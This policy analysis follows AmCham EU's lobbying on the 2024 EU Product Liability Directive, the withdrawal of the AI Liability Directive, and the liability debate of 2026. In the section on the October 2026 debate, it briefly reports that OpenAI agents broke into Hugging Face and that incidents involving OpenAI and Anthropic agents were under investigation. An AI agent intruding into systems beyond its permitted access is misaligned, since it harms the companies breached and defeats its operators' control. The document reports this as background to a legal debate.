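AmCham EU lost on standalone software, the threshold, the cap and fulfilment services. The final text also reversed its argument about remote updates. A manufacturer that can still supply updates remains in control of the product under Article 4(5), so under Article 11(2) it cannot escape liability by showing that a software defect arose after the sale.

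AmCham EU gained several smaller changes to the Commission's proposal. The open-source exemption moved into an article, although it kept the non-commercial condition that AmCham EU had left out. Defendants gained a right to request evidence from claimants. AmCham EU had also asked about updates, and under Recital 58 an update restarts the ten-year period only if it substantially modifies the product.

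The associations made a partial gain on data loss. They did not get the €1,000 minimum they had sought, but the Directive excludes data with any professional use, such as a folder that holds both family photos and work files. According to recital 22, this addresses the risk of "litigation in an excessive number of cases". AmCham EU had made much the same argument in 2022.

In other respects, the final text was worse for manufacturers than the proposal. The time limit for claims over injuries that are slow to appear rose from 15 years to 25, after the Council proposed 20 and Parliament 30. Compensation now covers non-material losses, such as pain and suffering, where national law allows it. The Directive also lets member states restrict the development risk defence for undiscoverable defects, an option the Commission had wanted to end. In complex cases, claimants no longer have to prove separately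 that the product contributed to the damage.

The "possible" test was the most important part of Parliament's version that AmCham EU avoided. It also avoided the 30-year limit and a presumption of causation for any product from the same production series as one already proven defective. But when Parliament gave way, industry lost Parliament's versions of the €1,000 minimum, a link between cybersecurity defects and breaches of the law, and an exemption for small software makers when another business was liable.

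If the app reached the market after 9 December 2026, the final text lets the insulin user claim against its developer without proving carelessness and request the app's test results. If complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect and a causal link are likely. The developer can also request relevant evidence from her.

### Did AmCham EU cause any of the changes?

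Other groups usually made the same requests as AmCham EU, so its successes are hard to credit to its own lobbying. Some co-signed joint texts with it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also opposed "blanket" strict liability for standalone software, in a submission to an Irish government consultation. BusinessEurope argued for excluding pure information before the Council adopted wording that did so. The governments also supported that exclusion and the rule on updates.

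The timing also makes it less likely that the autumn campaign played a large role. Parliament's committees had adopted two-way disclosure more than two weeks before the associations asked for it on 26 October. The Commission had chosen the "likely" test in September 2022 and the Council had kept it in June 2023, so AmCham EU was defending a test that two of the three institutions already supported. In its December statement, AmCham EU credited the Commission and the Council with holding that position and said that several governments had their own concerns about mandatory presumptions.

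The open-source exemption is the change AmCham EU is most likely to have influenced, because it asked for the exemption to be written into an article of the Directive ten months before Parliament's committees did so. But Jurzyca had also proposed excluding open-source software, and AmCham EU's request may not have caused the change. The European Parliament's report lists organisations that gave input on the draft, including Google, Meta, BSA, ITI and Amazon, which is a member of AmCham EU. AmCham EU itself is not listed, but the list was voluntary, so it may still have contributed.

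## 2025 and 2026: the AI Liability Directive is withdrawn and the debate returns

On 29 January 2025, seven weeks after the 2024 Directive entered into force, AmCham EU and eleven other industry associations asked EU policymakers to support the withdrawal of the AILD. Their joint statement, MedTech Europe's *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive* (2025), relied mainly on the 2024 Directive, which already covered software and AI and made claims easier to prove. The associations therefore considered the benefit of a second law "at best, unclear" and wanted governments to apply the first law and test it in practice before anyone considered another.

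AmCham EU had spent much of 2022 and 2023 trying to keep standalone software out of the revised Product Liability Directive. It can fairly cite the law as it now stands, even though it lost that argument. But if it had won on both directives, the insulin user would have had to prove the developer's fault without help from either law.

The request to wait was the best part of the statement, because no court had yet applied the new rules. But experience with the 2024 Directive would provide little evidence about the people and harms it does not cover, and covering them was the main reason for the AILD.

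The associations also listed the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and three other EU laws that apply to AI, along with national liability rules. They wrote that most of the EU laws had yet to take full effect and that nobody had assessed how they would work together. This is a reason for caution, but it weakens their claim that the AILD was unnecessary, because without such an assessment nobody could know that the laws left no gap. In a footnote, the associations claimed that Parliament's research service had confirmed "the absence of evidence of a clear legal gap", but the finding they described was only that the Commission had not explained clearly how the AILD would interact with other laws.

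They also warned that the AILD would disrupt contracts in which companies divide liability along a supply chain, and that it would raise costs and discourage investment. The concern about contracts has some basis, because companies as well as individuals could have used the AILD, but it does not address the case of an injured person who has no contract with the developer. They gave no figures for the effect on costs or investment, although the Commission had published an estimate that common rules would enlarge the AI market. They cited Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which had called for simpler regulation.

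### From the governments' doubts to the withdrawal

Before the AILD was withdrawn, Parliament and the Council had set it aside until they finished the AI Act, and governments had shown little interest in the proposal, according to Sasdelli's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. In July 2024 the European Commission sent both institutions a version that matched the wording of the finished AI Act. Hungary, which then chaired the Council, asked the member states for comments.

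The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (17 October 2024) contains replies from fourteen governments. Czechia found it hard to judge whether the rules were necessary without experience of such cases. It added that Czech law already had several kinds of no-fault liability, which new fault-based rules might overshadow. Denmark wanted to limit the AILD to high-risk AI. According to Nannini's *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* (2025), France wrote that the proposal did not seem justified and might "do more harm than good".

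Belgium's opposition also contributed to the AILD's withdrawal, but its objections were quite different from industry's because it found the directive too weak. It thought the system too complicated for the little that victims would gain, since they would still have to prove the fault, the damage and the link between the AI's output and the damage. It would have preferred special rules for AI inside the product liability law.

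Parliament's lead negotiator, the German centre-right MEP Axel Voss, still planned to continue work on the directive. On 21 January 2025 his assistant published a timetable with votes in early 2026. A week later the Internal Market Committee debated the proposal, on which it had to give an opinion. Its rapporteur, the Polish conservative Kosma Złotowski, rejected the text outright, according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. The Social Democrats and the radical left supported the proposal.

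The Commission adopted its work programme for 2025 on 11 February and listed the AILD among the proposals it would withdraw. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes the reason given in the annex: "No foreseeable agreement". The Commission would consider whether to make another proposal or try a different approach.

In May, the Internal Market Committee called the European Commission's proposal premature and unnecessary, and asked the Legal Affairs Committee, which was in charge of the file, to propose rejecting it. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025. On 3 December, the Legal Affairs Committee voted against challenging the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

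### Explanations for the withdrawal

The best-documented explanation for the withdrawal is the Commission's own, that the proposal was deadlocked. The governments' comments were mostly sceptical, and they predate both the joint statement and the new US administration. But "no foreseeable agreement" was a prediction, made before Voss had published a draft report, when the trilogues were still a long way off. Poland, which chaired the Council in early 2025, wanted to keep working on the proposal. EU proposals can also stay blocked for years without the Commission withdrawing them.

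The simplification agenda may explain why the Commission didn't wait. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised to "cut red tape" at the AI summit in Paris that week, and the work programme centred on the same aim. Nannini adds that Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the AILD, was publicly defending it on the day his colleagues decided to drop it. If so, the decision probably reflected the Commission's wider priorities more than a judgement by McGrath's department.

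The evidence for American pressure is mostly timing. US Vice President JD Vance criticised European technology rules at the summit on 11 February, the day the Commission adopted the programme. The programme was ready for adoption by then, so his speech is unlikely to have prompted the withdrawal. But the new administration's hostility to such rules was already known and may have influenced the Commission earlier. EU officials denied giving in to American pressure.

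Voss told the IAPP that the likely cause of the withdrawal was pressure from industry lobbyists who saw any liability rules as "an existential threat to their business models". He offered no evidence of particular meetings or promises, and he had just lost a file he was leading. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who opposed the AILD, gave more useful evidence at the committee debate on 28 January. She said that many of the stakeholders she had met wanted the proposal withdrawn because existing law covered every known case. Lobbyists were therefore making this argument to legislators before the joint statement came out.

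The joint statement came thirteen days before the Commission adopted the programme. That was too late to explain the governments' doubts, and probably late to influence a decision that the whole Commission had to approve. The associations asked policymakers to "support the withdrawal", which suggests that the idea was already circulating. AmCham EU, which had opposed new AI liability rules since January 2022, may have helped to introduce the idea through its members or in private meetings. But no public evidence links AmCham EU to the decision more closely than it links the other eleven signatories. The statement's most likely effect was to make an unpopular proposal slightly easier to drop.

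### The case against withdrawal

Nannini argues that the withdrawal made the law more complicated. Where the 2024 Directive does not apply, a company selling AI across the EU faces 27 national systems with different rules on fault, evidence and causation. He expects this to hurt European startups most, because they have to expand across borders early and, unlike large American companies, cannot afford lawyers in every country. He also points out that Draghi's report, which the associations cited in favour of withdrawal, named fragmented regulation as a barrier to growth.

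He is right that withdrawal leaves the differences between national laws in place, but the AILD would have removed only some of them. It set minimum rules on disclosure and two rebuttable presumptions, but it left the definition of fault largely to national law and let member states keep rules more favourable to claimants, so there would still have been 27 systems. He also cites research that the GDPR cut the profits of EU companies by 8.1% on average. The GDPR is a single EU regulation, so this finding suggests that common rules can be costly and is weak evidence of the cost of not having them. Peter Craddock, a lawyer interviewed by the IAPP, doubted that national differences usually change the outcome of a case much.

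Nannini's argument is still awkward for AmCham EU, which had accepted in January 2022 that incompatible national laws might justify EU action. Three years later, the joint statement cited national liability rules as a reason not to need the AILD, without discussing whether those rules differed. The two positions are compatible if the differences between national rules are tolerable in practice, but would no longer be if member states began to pass conflicting AI liability laws, as the Commission had feared in 2022.

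A study for Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, published on 24 July 2025, went much further than the AILD. Its author, named by Nannini as Bertolini, called the withdrawal a "complete reversal" of the Commission's original strategy and recommended strict liability for high-risk AI. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the company that provides or uses such a system would pay for any physical or virtual harm the system caused, even if the company had been careful. Its defences would be force majeure (an extraordinary event outside its control) and possibly reckless behaviour by the victim.

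This is stricter than the no-fault liability in the 2024 Directive, because the victim would not have to prove a defect, which is the hardest part of the insulin user's case. She would only have to show that the app caused her injury, and she might be able to claim against a clinic that used the app to treat her. Companies would also have to pay for some harm from systems that were as safe as anyone could expect, and Bertolini proposed no cap on the amount. AmCham EU's earlier argument about insurable risk would be stronger against this proposal than it was against the 2024 Directive.

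### Harms outside the 2024 Directive

The 2024 Directive does not cover discrimination, invasion of privacy, damage to reputation or pure financial loss (money lost without any injury or property damage). It also does not compensate companies for their own losses.

Financial loss may become the most common of these as companies sell AI agents that act for their users. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. If an agent misreads an instruction and sells a customer's shares at a bad price, the customer has to rely on national fault law or on the contract, which may put the loss on the customer.

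The AILD would have helped with some of these claims, though less than its supporters sometimes imply. It would not have helped a customer whose national law did not compensate pure financial loss. Where the law did, the customer would still have had to establish that the company was at fault.

The AILD might also have given nothing to some victims of discrimination. Suppose a bank's AI system gives women lower scores on loan applications, and an employee rejects an applicant after reading her score. Belgium drew attention to a recital that excluded damage caused by a human decision when the AI had only given information or advice, and quoted Hacker's warning that companies could avoid the law by having staff "rubberstamp" the output. The same recital could have been a problem for the insulin user, who read the app's advice and then injected the dose herself.

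Other EU laws also fill part of the gap. As Czechia noted, EU equality law already adjusts the burden of proof in some discrimination cases, and the GDPR gives people a right to compensation when a company breaches data protection rules. The gap is widest for financial loss and for people harmed by a company they have no contract with.

### The debate of October 2026

Security incidents brought liability back onto the agenda. According to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. In October the Commission was looking into incidents, some of them during testing, that involved agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, said in an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that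 several MEPs, including Voss, saw the incidents as evidence of gaps in the law.

The 2024 Directive covers these cases poorly. It applies only to products that a company has placed on the market or put into service, which may exclude an agent still in testing. A hacked company also could not use it to recover its losses.

Parliament debated AI governance on 22 October, and the parties that support von der Leyen split. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Social Democrat, called the withdrawal of the AILD a big mistake and asked the Commission to bring the law back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covered the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. But Voss, who belongs to the same political group as Kokalari, called for international inspections of AI and liability requirements.

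Van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. The 2024 Directive will soon treat defective AI products in much the same way, which makes the comparison less persuasive. It is more persuasive for harm that chargers do not cause, such as a hacked company or a lost job offer.

*European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) summarises the more careful case made by Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who helped to negotiate the AI Act. He argued that fines under the AI Act can punish a company but don't compensate anyone, and that victims still struggle to prove fault and causation, especially when an AI system acts autonomously. He is right about fines, and this answers both Kokalari and AmCham EU's advice in 2022 to wait for the AI Act. The difficulty victims face is a reason for some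 new rule on proof, but a weaker reason to revive the AILD, which dealt with only one part of the causal chain. In April 2025 Benifei and Voss had asked for an updated proposal, writing that negotiators had dropped safeguards from the AI Act on the promise that the AILD would provide them.

The Commission did not change its position. Commissioner Jozef Síkela said in the debate that the Commission had supported the AILD but had met "a big reluctance by the Council". He said the AI Act and the 2024 Directive cover some of the same issues.

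AmCham EU has not publicly changed the position it took in January 2025. Its Digital Economy Committee met MEPs in Strasbourg on 24 and 25 November 2026, a month after the debate. AmCham EU's account of the meetings lists a proposed law on cloud computing and AI, the simplification of digital rules and the revision of the Cybersecurity Act, but not liability. Liability may still have come up, though AmCham EU has little need to campaign on it while the Commission is unwilling to propose anything on it.

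### The deadline of 9 December 2026

Member states have to transpose the 2024 Directive by 9 December 2026, and some will be late. Germany is ready, as the Bundestag passed its law on 8 October. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, describes the law as the first comprehensive revision of German product liability since 1989. In Austria, the Justice Ministry's consultation on a draft closed only on 12 November. The government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

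The delay matters because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. If the insulin user lives in Germany and her app reaches the market after the deadline, she can rely on the new rules. In Austria she might have to rely on the 1988 law and argue that her app is a product, although Austrian courts must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as they can. The Austrian draft would cover products placed on the market after 8 December, so it might still help her even if it passes late.

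The AI Act is behind schedule too. In June 2026 MEPs approved a package of changes to it, which the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presents as support for companies that have to comply. According to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026), the duties for standalone high-risk systems, in areas such as recruitment and credit, now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for other high-risk systems start in August 2028. The insulin app, as a medical device, would probably belong to the second group.

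This undermines AmCham EU's argument that the AI Act's safety duties reduce the need for new liability rules. For almost a year after the 2024 Directive takes effect, and longer for some systems, companies will sell high-risk AI without having to meet most of those duties. During that time, liability will be one of their main legal reasons to be careful, along with older safety laws such as those on medical devices. Following AmCham EU's advice to see how the AI Act works before legislating further would now mean waiting until about 2029.

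The delay also makes it harder for claimants to use the 2024 Directive's presumption for breaches of safety law. A developer cannot breach an AI Act duty that does not yet apply, so until 2027 or 2028 claimants will have to rely on a different safety law or on one of the Directive's other presumptions. The AILD would have had the same problem, because for high-risk systems its presumption of causation depended largely on breaches of the AI Act.
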